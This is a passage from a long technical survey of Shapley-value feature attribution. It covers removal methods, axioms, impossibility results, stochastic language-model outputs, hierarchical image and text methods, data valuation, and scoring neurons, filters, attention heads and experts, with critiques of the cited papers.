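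Marginal removal has two versions, since the missing features can be drawn from the data together or separately. Suppose two features are either both 0 or both 1, equally often, and the model multiplies them. At the input (1, 1) the output is 1. If the features are drawn together, the average output with both missing is 1/2, and each feature gets 1/4. If they are drawn separately, the mixed cases (0, 1) and (1, 0) also appear, so that average falls to 1/4 and each feature gets 3/8. With a baseline of zeros, each gets 1/2.

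Marginal and conditional removal give the same results when the features are independent. When they are not, conditional removal requires an estimate of how the features depend on one another. The simplest estimate averages the model's outputs over the training cases that match the known values. It fails when a value is so precise that only one training case has it. If every feature has such a value, the first feature added identifies the case and receives all the credit, so the features get equal credit when averaged over all orderings.

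Sundararajan and Najmi observed this with data on 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model used only three of ten features, but conditional removal also gave credit to the other seven. After they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features got identical credit. Treating similar values as equal reduced the problem, but the results then depended on how similar the values had to be.

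Conditional credit can also move in the wrong direction. In one of their examples, the output is 100x + y and the data contain the points (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally often. Raising y from 0 to 1 at x = 1 raises the output by 1, but y's credit falls from about 16.1 to −7.9. This happens because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1, so knowing that y is 0 implies that the output is high.

They also claim that conditional removal violates linearity, but their example does not show this. It compares a game with two features to games that leave out whichever feature the model does not use. If both features are players in all the games, the credits add up as linearity requires.

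Sundararajan and Najmi prefer baseline removal and give it a uniqueness theorem of its own. When features can take continuous values, infinitely many methods satisfy the usual four axioms. Two additions leave only the Shapley value with baseline removal:

- Changing a feature's units, for instance from Celsius to Fahrenheit, must not change the credits.
- If the output never falls when a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its credit.

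If a proportionality condition replaces the second of these, the only remaining method is Integrated Gradients. The condition applies when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is 0, and it requires each feature's credit to be proportional to its value. Integrated Gradients moves all features together in a straight line from the baseline to the input, and credits each feature with the changes in output that it causes along the way. For the model (x₁ + x₂)³ at the input (5, 1), Integrated Gradients credits the features with 180 and 36, while the Shapley value credits them with 170 and 46. Choosing between the two methods means choosing between two further axioms.

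The analyst must also choose the baseline. For a rejected loan applicant, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest setting age in the baseline to the applicant's own age. Age then gets no credit, and the explanation covers only what the applicant can change. This helps the applicant, but a lender could choose a baseline in the same way to keep an embarrassing feature out of the explanation.

A computational shortcut can also change the game. For neural networks, Lundberg and Lee proposed a fast method that applies the Shapley value layer by layer. For the model x₁x₂x₃, with all features at 1 and a baseline of 0, the ordinary Shapley value gives each feature 1/3. If the network first multiplies x₁ and x₂, the layered method gives credits of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it first multiplies x₂ and x₃, the credits are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. These are the Owen values for two different groupings, so the order of the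 calculation acts like a hierarchy that nobody deliberately chose.

### What linearity and efficiency mean for a model

Even after the game is chosen, the axioms need a justification that suits models. Linearity means that if one model averages the outputs of several others, its attributions are the averages of theirs. This is convenient for a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The property holds for the forest's score but not for a decision based on that score. If a bank approves every loan with a score above a threshold, the forest's decision is not the average of the trees' decisions, so the attributions for its decision need not be the averages of theirs.

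Efficiency makes sense for dividing money, but nobody has to divide a model's output. When a model multiplies two features that are both 1, setting either to 0 lowers the output by 1. Leave-one-out credits each feature with 1, which correctly describes the effect of removing it. An efficient rule must give the two features credits that sum to 1, so the credits cannot both equal that effect.

*Beyond Shapley Values* calls efficiency the critical axiom because it ties the attributions to a quantity the analyst wants to explain, and gives the other axioms little weight. The paper recommends choosing that quantity first, then a worth function that equals it when all features are present, and finally a rule for dividing it. The rule may be any weighted average over orders of arrival or any member of the Harsanyi set.

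The paper also considers the worth function the most important of these choices, because no division rule can correct a bad one. Its example is the model x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ with two correlated features. Under conditional removal, feature 1's Shapley value contains terms in x₂ and x₂² multiplied by the correlation. With the same division rule, a newer worth function that accounts for the dependence differently gives x₁ + x₁x₂/2, which is much closer to the model's formula.

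In another of the paper's examples, three features each have variance 1, and the model is x₁ + x₂. The model does not use feature 3, but that feature has correlation ρ with feature 1. The analyst divides the variance of the output among the features, and the worth of a set is the share of the variance that its features can explain. The Shapley value gives feature 3 a share of ρ²/4, but a proportional rule, which is not linear, gives it 0 and the other two 1/2 each.

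However, if feature 3 is a perfect copy of feature 1, the two are interchangeable in this game, so any symmetric rule must give them equal attributions even though the model uses only one of them.

Users of the wider families still have to choose a rule, because for the model that multiplies two features, these families allow any division of the 1, including giving all of it to either feature. As with asymmetric Shapley values, an unequal split requires evidence from outside the game. Without such evidence, an equal split is a reasonable convention because it requires no further information about the features, but it does not measure what each one did.

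### What attributions cannot tell about nearby inputs

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if an input changed. For example, a rejected applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that efficiency and a form of linearity can make attributions useless for such questions.

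The theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness is efficiency relative to a baseline, meaning that the attributions sum to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline distribution. Linearity here applies to models that are sums of functions of single features, and requires each feature to get the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP with marginal removal have both properties.

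The problem already appears with one feature. Suppose an applicant earns 50,000 dollars, the baseline income is 30,000, and two models score the applicant as follows:

| Income | 30,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Model B | 60 | 70 | 60 | 50 |

Completeness gives income an attribution of 60 − 60 = 0 in both models, but a higher income would increase the applicant's score in model A and reduce it in model B. Lowering model A's score at an income of 30,000 from 60 to 40 raises the attribution to 20 without changing the model near the applicant's income. A feature with an attribution of 0 can therefore still affect the output, and increasing a feature with a positive attribution may not increase the output.

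The general proof likewise fixes the model's behaviour near the input and changes it further away, where the baseline lies, to give the attribution any desired value. Two models that behave in opposite ways near the input can therefore receive the same attribution.

Now suppose a user looks only at the attribution and has to decide which of two kinds of local behaviour the model has. Take the probability of a correct answer for each kind, in the worst case over all possible models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the two probabilities sum to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. The theorem has three conditions:

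- The feature can vary continuously around the input.
- Part of the baseline distribution lies outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about.
- The possible models include those that combine the behaviour in question near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere.

Neural networks of moderate size usually meet the third condition. The theorem concerns the worst case, so attributions could still work well for models trained in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten trained networks for each. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range and compared the result with the attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods that examine only the neighbourhood of the input sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well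 on images.

Most attribution methods still identify the behaviour of linear models correctly. For other models, the gradient, which is the model's slope at the input, gives a reliable answer if the change is small enough. For larger changes, one can run the model on many nearby inputs, provided there is a known limit on how steeply its output can change. In an example with ten features, about 20,000 runs detect a relevant effect more than 90 percent of the time and never report one that is absent, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. The paper does not prove a similar theorem for conditional removal, though its authors expect one.

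The theorem limits what a user can infer from SHAP and Integrated Gradients. An attribution of 0 for income correctly indicates that the score is the same at 50,000 as at the baseline, but the applicant wanted to know something else. Sarpong and Commey describe the result as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, although SHAP and Integrated Gradients do satisfy completeness and linearity.

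### When the same input gives different outputs

The axioms also assume that v(S) is a single number. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines how this affects the axioms. In its experiment, a prompt lists a patient's symptoms and asks for the likely disease. The symptoms are the players, and the worth of a set is the similarity between the answer to a prompt with only those symptoms and the answer to the full prompt.

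With two symptoms, the Shapley values are

φ₁ = [v(1) − v(∅)]/2 + [v(12) − v(2)]/2,
φ₂ = [v(2) − v(∅)]/2 + [v(12) − v(1)]/2,

where v(∅) is the score of a prompt without symptoms. Efficiency holds because v(1) and v(2) cancel when one adds the two lines. If the program queries the language model again for each term, however, v(1) might be 0.6 in the first line and 0.7 in the second. The sum is then off by (0.6 − 0.7)/2 = −0.05.

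Caching prevents this by storing the first result for each set and reusing it, so the worth function is fixed. Naudot and colleagues prove that the cached version satisfies efficiency (relative to v(∅)), symmetry and the null-player axiom. With ten symptoms, it makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 queries, one for each set, while the version without a cache makes 10,240.

Without a cache, efficiency is no longer guaranteed. Naudot and colleagues show that symmetry and the null-player axiom still hold, but only for the scores the program happens to measure. If adding a symptom leaves every measured score unchanged, the symptom gets 0. This guarantee is weak, because random variation will usually change some scores even if the symptom doesn't affect the probabilities of the answers.

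Caching does not solve that problem, because the scores with and without the symptom still come from separate random answers. The axioms hold for the stored scores, but a new cache would contain different scores and produce different attributions.

A more stable approach defines v(S) as the expected score over all possible answers. This is an ordinary game, so its Shapley values satisfy all four axioms. One can estimate them by averaging several answers for each set. Naudot and colleagues note that averaging reduces the noise but does not restore efficiency if the program draws new answers each time it needs the same worth. The program can restore efficiency by storing the average for each set and reusing it.

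The paper sets linearity aside because it never combines games, but linearity explains why averaging over caches works. The average of the attributions from separate caches equals the attribution for their average scores. As the number of caches grows, this approaches the attribution for the expected scores. The variation between caches is also informative because a single cache can make the system look less random than it is in use.

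## Hierarchical attribution of a model's inputs

If each pixel is a player, a 224 × 224 image has 50,176 players, far too many to compute exact Shapley values. Some methods therefore arrange the pixels in a tree, and others do the same with words or training examples. A tree reduces the number of model runs, and its branches, such as a phrase or a part of an object, are easier to interpret than single pixels or words. But the credits then depend on the tree, and several of these methods depart from the rule or the axioms used to justify them.

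### Image trees that follow colour

The SHAP software includes a program for images, the Partition Explainer, that cuts the picture in half across its longer side, cuts each half in the same way, and continues down to single pixels. The cuts ignore the content of the picture, so they often run through the middle of an object. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, replace this grid with a tree built from the image. Their program starts with single pixels and repeatedly merges the two adjacent regions for which

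(squared colour range) × (area) × √(perimeter)

is smallest, with all three quantities measured on the merged region. Small, compact regions of even colour merge first, and the last merge produces the whole image.

The program divides the credit by working down the tree. At each split, it credits each part with the average of what that part adds when the other part is absent and when the other part is present. Once the program reaches single pixels, this leads to the levels value. Additional model runs bring the result closer to the levels value rather than to the Shapley value, which Rashid and colleagues say the result approximates.

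Expanding the first five levels of the tree completely takes 682 model runs, and each further level multiplies that number by about four. The program therefore has a fixed limit, usually 100, 500 or 1,000 runs. It keeps splitting the region with the largest credit until it reaches the limit, then shares the credit of each unsplit region equally among its pixels.

Stopping early preserves efficiency because each split preserves the total, but it may violate the null-player axiom. For example, a model with three pixels and the tree (1,2),3 might output 1 whenever pixel 1 is present and 0 otherwise. The levels value gives the pixels 1, 0 and 0. If the budget runs out before the region {1, 2} splits, the program gives them 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so pixel 2 gets half the credit even though it never affects the output. Stopping early can also violate linearity, because the regions that the program splits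 depend on the model.

Rashid and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks with 274 to 621 images each. The tasks covered object recognition with three different networks, object detection, facial features and defects in hazelnuts. The researchers compared the method with the halving grid, five gradient-based methods and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for partly masked images. Two of the four scores record the model's output as pixels are inserted into a blank image or deleted from the full image, starting with the highest-ranked. The other two measure how well the highest-ranked pixels overlap with a known outline of the object.

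On average across the tasks, the colour tree did better than the grid, and it surpassed most of the competing methods with only 100 model runs. But for ResNet50, a widely used classifier, the grid did slightly better on insertion and worse on deletion.

The overlap scores depend a good deal on how the tree is built. In a test on 100 images, removing colour from the merging formula reduced the best overlap by 24 percent, while removing the perimeter reduced it by about 4 percent. An object's outline is usually also an edge between colours, so credits spread over regions of even colour tend to follow it. This helps locate the object but is weak evidence of what the network used. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a correct attribution highlights the water and gets a poor overlap score.

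To avoid this problem, one of the seven tasks uses an artificial model whose output is the proportion of the object's pixels that are present, so the outline is the right answer by construction. This game is additive, so no set of two or more pixels has a nonzero dividend. Every tree, including the grid, therefore gives the same credits once it is fully expanded, with an equal share for each pixel of the object and 0 for the rest. The experiment shows that the colour tree reaches these credits with far fewer runs, but it can't show which tree divides joint effects better, because this model has no joint effects.

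In a user study, 20 graduate students ranked four explanations for each of four images by how much they helped them understand the prediction. The colour tree came first in 51 percent of the 80 rankings, ahead of the gradient-based method GradCAM with 33 percent, LIME with 10 percent and the grid with 6 percent. The difference from the grid was clear, but the differences from GradCAM (p = 0.079) and LIME (p = 0.092) were not significant at the usual 0.05 level. The students said they liked the crisp maps with little noise, but a wrong attribution over the same regions would look just as crisp.

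### O-Shap's tree and its axioms

*Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, 2026) builds its tree partly from the model's outputs. O-Shap first uses an edge detector to divide the image into small segments. It then runs the model on each segment alone, with the rest of the image set to a mean value, and merges adjacent segments with similar outputs. It repeats this until the whole image is one segment, usually after four or five levels, and then divides the credit using the Owen value extended to several levels.

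The tree is supposed to be consistent, meaning that if the model recognises a dog in a segment, it should also recognise a dog in every larger segment that contains it. Zhou and his co-authors offer a proof of this, but it assumes that the output for a merged segment is the average of the outputs for its parts, which a neural network does not guarantee. The proof also assumes that merged segments have similar outputs, but merging continues until only one segment is left, so the last merges may join segments with very different outputs.

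Zhou and colleagues justify the Owen value by a uniqueness claim. They state that it is the only rule with four properties, and refer to Owen for the proof. Two of the properties are efficiency and linearity. The other two are new versions of the remaining Shapley axioms:

- *Group symmetry.* Two features in the same group receive equal credit if they are interchangeable when added to any set of the group's other members.
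- *Group dummy.* If adding a whole group never changes the output, whichever other groups are present, every feature in that group receives 0.

The following game is a counterexample to the claim. The groups are {1, 2} and {3}, and a set is worth 1 if it contains player 1 and 0 otherwise. A rule that gives each group its Shapley value in the group game and divides this equally among the group's members gives the players 1/2, 1/2 and 0, whereas the Owen value gives them 1, 0 and 0.

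The equal-shares rule has all four properties in every game. It is efficient because the groups' Shapley values sum to v(N), and it is linear because both of its steps are linear. Group symmetry holds because members of a group always receive the same amount. Group dummy holds because a group that adds nothing has a Shapley value of 0, so each of its members receives 0.

The list lacks Owen's null-player axiom for single players. That axiom would exclude this rule, because player 2 adds nothing and still receives 1/2. ShapBPT produced the same division of 1/2, 1/2 and 0 when its budget ran out.

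The list lacks symmetry between groups as well as the null-player axiom. A rule could bring in the groups in a fixed order and apply the Shapley value within each group as it arrives. This rule is efficient and linear, gives null players 0 and treats members of the same group symmetrically, but it differs from the Owen value. For example, take the groups {1, 2} and {3} in a game worth 1 only when players 1 and 3 are both present. If {1, 2} comes first, the rule gives players 1, 2 and 3 the values 0, 0 and 1, while the Owen value gives them 1/2, 0 and 1/2.

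The Owen value also violates two of the four properties as stated. In the game just described, neither player 1 nor player 2 achieves anything without player 3, so they are interchangeable if we consider only sets within their own group. Group symmetry therefore requires them to receive equal credit, but the Owen value gives them 1/2 and 0. The Owen value violates group dummy in a game where player 1 adds 1 to the worth of every set it joins and player 2 subtracts 1. The group as a whole never changes the worth, so group dummy requires both players to receive 0, but the Owen value gives them 1 and −1.

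Owen's own five axioms avoid these problems. The mistake does not affect the credits O-Shap computes, because the program uses Owen's formula, but it invalidates the stated reason for choosing that formula.

### Do redundant pixels get nothing?

The two new properties respond to an objection to the ordinary axioms. In an image, a pixel may have no effect when its neighbours are present, because the network combines information from the whole neighbourhood. Zhou and colleagues argue that the dummy axiom therefore gives about 0 to every pixel in such a region, even though the region as a whole matters.

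Suppose that either of two pixels is enough to raise the output from 0 to 1. Each pixel adds 1 to the empty set, so neither is a null player, even though each adds nothing when the other is already present. The null player axiom therefore does not apply, and the Shapley value gives each pixel 1/2. With m such pixels, each gets 1/m, which may be small, but the region still receives the full credit of 1. Leave-one-out would instead give every pixel 0.

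Strictly speaking, a region of an image cannot affect the output on its own if none of its pixels ever adds anything to any set of the others. The region's pixels could then be inserted one by one without changing the output, so inserting the whole region would have no effect either.

They object to symmetry on the grounds that two pixels in an image are hardly ever interchangeable. That may well be true, but it only means that the axiom rarely constrains the attributions.

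The Owen value gives 0 to every null player, so it is the wrong choice for someone who wants every pixel of a telephone to share in the telephone's credit, including pixels that make no difference. Dividing the credit equally within each group would give every pixel a share. Kamijo's rule could too, because it divides a group's gain from outsiders equally among its members.

### What O-Shap's results compare

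The O-Shap experiments use five image datasets and one table of census data. The main comparison uses each method to explain a ResNet50 classifier on photographs with known object outlines. The table below gives four of the scores for O-Shap, SHAP without groups, and h-SHAP, an earlier hierarchical method. Higher scores are better.

| Score | SHAP | h-SHAP | O-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean overlap with the object | 0.278 | 0.225 | 0.338 |
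| Energy-based pointing game | 0.566 | 0.478 | 0.569 |
| Agreement with a box around the object | 0.615 | 0.494 | 0.471 |
| F1 score | 0.402 | 0.411 | 0.417 |

O-Shap is clearly ahead on overlap, almost level with the best competitor on two scores, and third on the bounding box. These figures do not isolate the effect of the tree, because the methods also differ in other ways. Isolating it would require comparing the Owen value across several trees. Zhou and colleagues do compare their tree with the grid and with patches based on colour and distance, but they show heat maps for six images and leave both alternatives out of the table of scores. They also announce a test of how predictions change when features are perturbed, but the table does not include its results.

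SHAP took 1.64 seconds for an image of 32 × 32 pixels and 4.19 seconds for one of 256 × 256. The paper describes this growth as exponential, but the time rose only about 2.6-fold for 64 times as many pixels, so SHAP must have been estimating the Shapley values rather than computing them exactly. O-Shap was faster at both sizes, at 0.32 and 3.19 seconds, although its time grew about tenfold.

### Trees over words

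Researchers had applied hierarchies to text before these image methods appeared. HEDGE, from 2020, starts with the whole sentence and divides it into shorter and shorter runs of adjacent words, using a score for how strongly the words interact. In 2021, Die Zhang and colleagues proposed interaction trees, which record the strong interactions between the words of a sentence. They defined these interactions through Shapley values. Both methods produce the tree as a result of the analysis. Owen's and Winter's theorems determine how to divide credit among groups that are already given, so they do not justify the scores these methods produce.

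Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PE*, object that methods limited to adjacent words miss connections across a sentence. In their example, a sentence begins "Even in moments of sorrow" and ends with happiness, and the words "Even" and "sorrow" belong together. An earlier attempt to combine non-adjacent words took time that grew with the cube of the sentence length.

Poincaré Explanation starts from the lists of numbers that the language model BERT uses to represent words. It projects these into hyperbolic space, a curved space that suits branching structures. One projection captures how close a word is in meaning to each category that the classifier can predict. Another places words so that the distances between them match their distances in the sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on grammatically. The method then builds its own tree by joining the pairs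 with the lowest scores first. A pair's score combines its contribution to the prediction, its distance in meaning and its depth in the dependency tree.

Chen and colleagues state the Shapley value but measure contributions with leave-one-out instead. They argue that there is no need to examine every combination of words, because the attention mechanism in a language model does not depend on the order of its inputs and a trained model can fill in missing words from the context. However, the orders in Shapley's formula are a way of averaging over the sets of words that may already be present, not word orders, and a model that ignores word order can still respond differently to different sets.

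The replacement violates the efficiency axiom and gives no credit to redundant words. Suppose a film review contains the words "superb" and "brilliant". Either word alone raises the classifier's score by 10, and both together also raise it by 10. The word "funny" adds 4 whether or not the other words are present, so the full review scores 14.

| Rule | superb | brilliant | funny | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
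| Shapley value | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Leave-one-out correctly shows that deleting either word of praise alone changes nothing. But it omits the two words' combined effect, which is the most important source of the 14 points.

A word's final score departs even further from the axioms. It is the word's leave-one-out contribution minus weighted distances from the centre of the predicted category and from the origin of the grammar space. A word that the classifier ignores can therefore have a nonzero score.

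Chen and his co-authors tested Poincaré Explanation with BERT on film reviews, questions and business reviews. They deleted the highest-scoring words and measured how far the predicted probability fell. When they deleted 20 percent of the words, the fall was larger than with an earlier hierarchical method based on leave-one-out, by 0.235 on the film reviews and 0.067 on the business reviews. Removing the contribution term from the score did more harm than removing either distance. But the formula for the word scores does not use the tree, so these results do not measure the tree's quality.

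### SyntaxShap and the loss of efficiency

A dependency tree can also determine which sets of words the calculation uses. *SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) explains the next word that a language model predicts. The main word of the sentence is at the first level of the tree, the words that depend on it are at the second, and so on. An allowed set at a given level consists of all words above that level and any selection of the words at that level. A word's credit is the unweighted average of what it adds to the allowed sets at its own level or above that do not contain it.

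This rule is additive, gives null words 0 and gives equal credit to interchangeable words at the same level, but it is not efficient. Amara and colleagues attribute this to language models being non-monotonic, which means that adding a word can lower the probability of the prediction. That cannot be the reason, because the Shapley value is efficient in non-monotonic games too. For example, let v(1) = 2, v(2) = 0 and v(12) = 1. Adding word 2 to word 1 reduces the worth, but the Shapley values are 1.5 and −0.5, which sum to v(12).

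The failure also occurs in a game where adding a word never lowers the value. Suppose word 2 depends on word 1, and the two words are worth 1 together and 0 separately. Word 1 can join only the empty set, where it adds 0. Word 2 can join the empty set or word 1, where it adds 0 or 1, for an average of 1/2. The credits sum to 1/2 instead of 1.

SyntaxShap violates efficiency because it averages each word's contributions over a separate list of allowed sets, and these lists do not combine into complete orders of arrival. In the example, word 2 arrives first in half of its cases, even though word 1 never arrives second. Restricting the sets need not violate efficiency by itself. If word 1 always had to arrive first, the precedence Shapley value would still be efficient, giving the words 0 and 1.

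A weighted version divides each word's credit by its level in the tree, on the assumption that words near the top are more important. A second-level word that adds 1 to every set receives 1/2, so this version also violates the full dummy axiom.

Amara and her co-authors tested both versions on two language models, GPT-2 and the larger Mistral 7B. They kept the half of the words with the highest credit and measured how much the probabilities of the ten most likely next words changed. The table gives the results for a set of general statements and a set of sentences from everyday stories, and lower values are better.

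| Ranking of words | Mistral, statements | Mistral, stories | GPT-2, statements | GPT-2, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.711 | 0.657 | 0.572 | 0.578 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.760 | 0.705 | 0.257 | 0.253 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.786 | 0.723 | 0.283 | 0.284 |
| SHAP's Partition Explainer | 0.708 | 0.667 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
| SyntaxShap | 0.638 | 0.612 | 0.350 | 0.357 |
| SyntaxShap, weighted | 0.674 | 0.637 | 0.429 | 0.414 |

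SyntaxShap did best on Mistral, where leave-one-out and sampled Shapley values did worse than a random ranking. On GPT-2, those two methods did best. The axioms are the same for both models, so they cannot explain the reversal. A method's score in this test evidently depends on how the model's output changes when half the words in a sentence are missing.

A smaller experiment used 22 sentences in which Mistral's prediction ignored a negation, as in "A father is not a father". People would expect the negation to get little credit, but SyntaxShap ranked it the most important word in more than 80 percent of the sentences. Amara and her co-authors infer that the model reasons differently from people. The negation may instead have changed the probability of the predicted word without preventing the mistake, or the attribution could be wrong. The experiment does not distinguish these explanations.

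### A new game at each level for training data

Trees can also organise training examples. The worth of a set of examples is the performance of a model trained on it. In *From Points to Coalitions*, Xiao, Dou and colleagues (2025) first train a network that represents each example as a point and tends to place examples with different labels far apart. A clustering algorithm then divides the points into clusters of similar size and keeps dividing those clusters until they are small.

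The clusters at each level are the players in a new game. The value of a set of clusters is the performance of a model trained on their examples, plus a bonus for the average distance between examples with different labels. The program estimates each cluster's Shapley value from random orderings of the clusters. It then divides each cluster's credit among its parts in proportion to each part's value alone, which sets the total credit for the game at the next level. At the lowest level, it computes exact Shapley values within small groups and divides the credit equally within groups that are too large for this.

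Splitting a branch's credit among its parts in proportion to their solo worth ignores joint gains. If two parts are worth nothing alone but are valuable together, the proportions are 0/0 and the split is undefined. The levels value instead uses the same worth function throughout and accounts for what the parts of a branch achieve together and with parts outside it.

Xiao and colleagues prove that the method satisfies efficiency approximately. The sum of the examples' credits differs from the total worth by at most the sum of the sampling errors at each level, plus an error term for groups that divide their credit equally. They also prove that the difference disappears if the program computes the worth of the full dataset directly, as the published algorithm does. In either case, the total includes the bonus for distance, so the credits do not sum to the model's performance alone.

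The other axioms hold only in a limited sense. Interchangeable examples are guaranteed similar credit only if they are in the same small group, and the game within that group determines whether an example counts as a null player. Additivity requires the tree and the proportions to stay fixed. But the proportions depend on the worth function, so adding two games generally changes them, as in the earlier case of partners who share gains in proportion to their solo earnings.

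The researchers trained models on the 30 percent of examples with the highest credit. On census data, these models had a balanced accuracy of 0.844, compared with 0.828 when the examples were chosen by sampled Shapley values without a tree. On images of clothing, the accuracies were 0.891 and 0.879. According to the abstract, valuation is up to 100 times faster, but on the four main datasets the reported speedup over sampled Shapley values is only 3.6 to 5.4 times. The tree also helps when new data arrive, since only the affected branches need recalculating. In a simulated stream of website visits, this kept 99.6 percent of the predictive gain of a full recalculation with 2.5 times less computing.

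Another experiment divided a payment among five data sellers. It again used leave-one-out, treating the drop in accuracy after removing a seller's data as that seller's true contribution. The hierarchical method's payments correlated with these drops at 0.94, compared with 0.89 for sampled Shapley values. This is an odd way to judge a method presented as a form of Shapley value, because if two sellers offered the same data, both of their "true" contributions could be 0. With only five sellers, training on each of the 31 nonempty sets of sellers would have given exact Shapley values for comparison. The published payment shares also add up to 1.10 rather than 1.

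### What a better deletion score shows

Deletion tests are the most direct evidence for several of these methods, but they use the credits only to rank the inputs. Each test starts from the full input and removes inputs in ranked order, so it covers only one sequence of sets. In the example of the manufacturer and its two distributors, the Shapley, Owen and Banzhaf values and leave-one-out all rank the firms in the same order. They would therefore get identical deletion scores, although they credit distributor 3 with 6, 8, 5 and 16 respectively.

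The result of a deletion test also depends on how many words are deleted. In the film review, leave-one-out ranks "funny" first, and deleting that word lowers the score by 4. The Shapley ranking begins with one of the two words of praise, and deleting it does not change the score, so leave-one-out does better after one deletion. The Shapley ranking does better after two deletions, when the score has fallen by 10, compared with 4 under leave-one-out.

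A good deletion score shows that the highest-ranked inputs have a large effect when they are removed in the way the test removes them. Crediting an improvement to the tree requires changing only the tree and keeping the rule, the budget and the replacement values the same. The comparison between ShapBPT and the halving grid comes closest to this, and it supports the claim that a colour tree finds influential regions with fewer model runs.

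It does not show that the colour tree divides joint effects correctly. In the earlier model that multiplies three features, the grouping determined whether feature 1 received 1/4 or 1/2. Deleting any of the three features reduces that model's output to 0, so both groupings would get the same deletion score.

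## Credit for the internal parts of a model

Analysts can also treat the internal parts of a model as the players. A neural network computes its output in layers, and each layer contains smaller units such as neurons. In a language model, these units include attention heads, which carry information from one word to another. The worth v(S) is some measure of the network's behaviour when only the parts in S work normally. The analyst must specify the measure, the data and what the remaining parts output instead.

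### Switching off filters

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) applies this idea to image classifiers. The players are filters, each of which is a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different places in an image. Filters from all layers take part in one game, so the values reflect effects between layers as well as within them. In the main experiment, v(S) is the network's accuracy when every filter outside S is fixed at its average output over a set of validation images. The network keeps its weights because retraining it for every set would take far too long.

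A filter's credit can depend on which constant replaces its output. Suppose a filter outputs 5 for every image, and the next layer relies on that 5. Replacing the output with its average changes nothing, so the filter is a null player and gets no credit. Replacing it with 0 could ruin the network's performance, and the filter would then get a lot of credit.

Ghorbani and Zou write that the values sum to the accuracy of the full network. Strictly, they sum to that accuracy minus the accuracy of a network with no working filters, which gives the same answer for every image. Their second network classifies faces by gender and is 98 percent accurate, but 60 percent of the test images belong to one of the two classes. A constant answer is therefore right for 40 or 60 percent of the images, and the filters' values sum only to the remaining accuracy.

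Their larger network, Inception-v3, has 17,216 filters, so they estimated the values by removing filters in random orders. They stopped each order once the network had become useless, and they concentrated the sampling on filters whose place in the top 100 was still uncertain. Each shortcut reduced the work about tenfold.

Switching off the 10 filters with the highest Shapley values reduced the accuracy of Inception-v3 from 74 to 38 percent, and switching off the top 20 reduced it to 8 percent. Switching off 20 random filters made no difference. When filters were ranked by conductance, a competing method based on gradients, about twice as many had to be switched off to reduce accuracy to chance.

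Other worth functions produce other rankings. For the gender classifier, Ghorbani and Zou used accuracy on a set of faces with equal numbers of black women, white women, black men and white men as the worth function. Switching off the filters with the most negative values raised accuracy for black women from 54.7 to 81.9 percent, and overall accuracy from 84.9 to 91.7 percent.

In another game, the worth of a set of filters was the success rate of an attacker who alters images imperceptibly, minus the accuracy on unaltered images. The filters' values in this game had a rank correlation of only 0.3 with their values for accuracy. Removing the 16 highest-ranked filters reduced the attacks' success rate from nearly 100 percent to 0.1 percent and accuracy on unaltered images from 74 to 67 percent. The modified network was still vulnerable to new attacks designed for it.

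### Redundant and complementary heads

These experiments removed many filters at once. Two games, each with two attention heads, show that a Shapley value does not predict what happens when a single part is removed. Either head is enough for the network to give the right answer in the first game, but the network needs both in the second.

| | Either head suffices | Both heads needed |
|---|---|---|
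| Worth of one head alone | 1 | 0 |
| Worth of both heads | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each head | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Interaction index of the pair | −1 | +1 |
| Loss from switching off one head | 0 | 1 |

Two games can have the same Shapley values even though switching off one head changes nothing in one game and eliminates the result in the other. The interaction index, which measures how much players gain or lose by acting together, differs between the two games.

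The way the Shapley value splits credit among interchangeable parts matters for pruning, which means removing parts to make a network smaller. Suppose any one of four heads is enough for a worth of 1, and a fifth head adds 0.3 to the worth of any set it joins. The four heads get 1/4 each and the fifth gets 0.3. Removing the four lowest-ranked heads reduces the worth from 1.3 to 0.3, although removing any three of them would have left it at 1.3.

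### Scores without removal

Some recent pruning methods use the language of Shapley values for games in which every part keeps working. *SHAPE* (Zhang, 2026) studies language models whose layers contain many small networks, called experts. A router sends each word to a few experts in each layer. The experts in a layer are the players, and the worth of a set is the number of times the router chooses exactly that set as the model processes 25 examples of a task.

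The router always chooses the same number of experts, so it never chooses a smaller set. Zhang estimates the worth of each smaller set from the number of different chosen sets that contain it, and says the resulting score is not meant to recover the exact Shapley value. The score also does not depend on what the experts compute, so an expert that outputs 0 for every word could still score well if the router often chose it.

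The method nevertheless worked well in tests. After Zhang removed 40 percent of the experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B, its average score on seven benchmarks was 81.31, compared with 82.92 for the full model. Keeping the most frequently chosen experts instead gave an average of 57.33, and the best competing method gave 79.05. But almost all of the lead over that competitor comes from one benchmark, GPQA-Diamond, where the pruned model scored 67.68 and the full model 58.59. A nine-point gain from deleting experts is surprising, and the result needs to be repeated before anyone attributes it to a better way of scoring experts.

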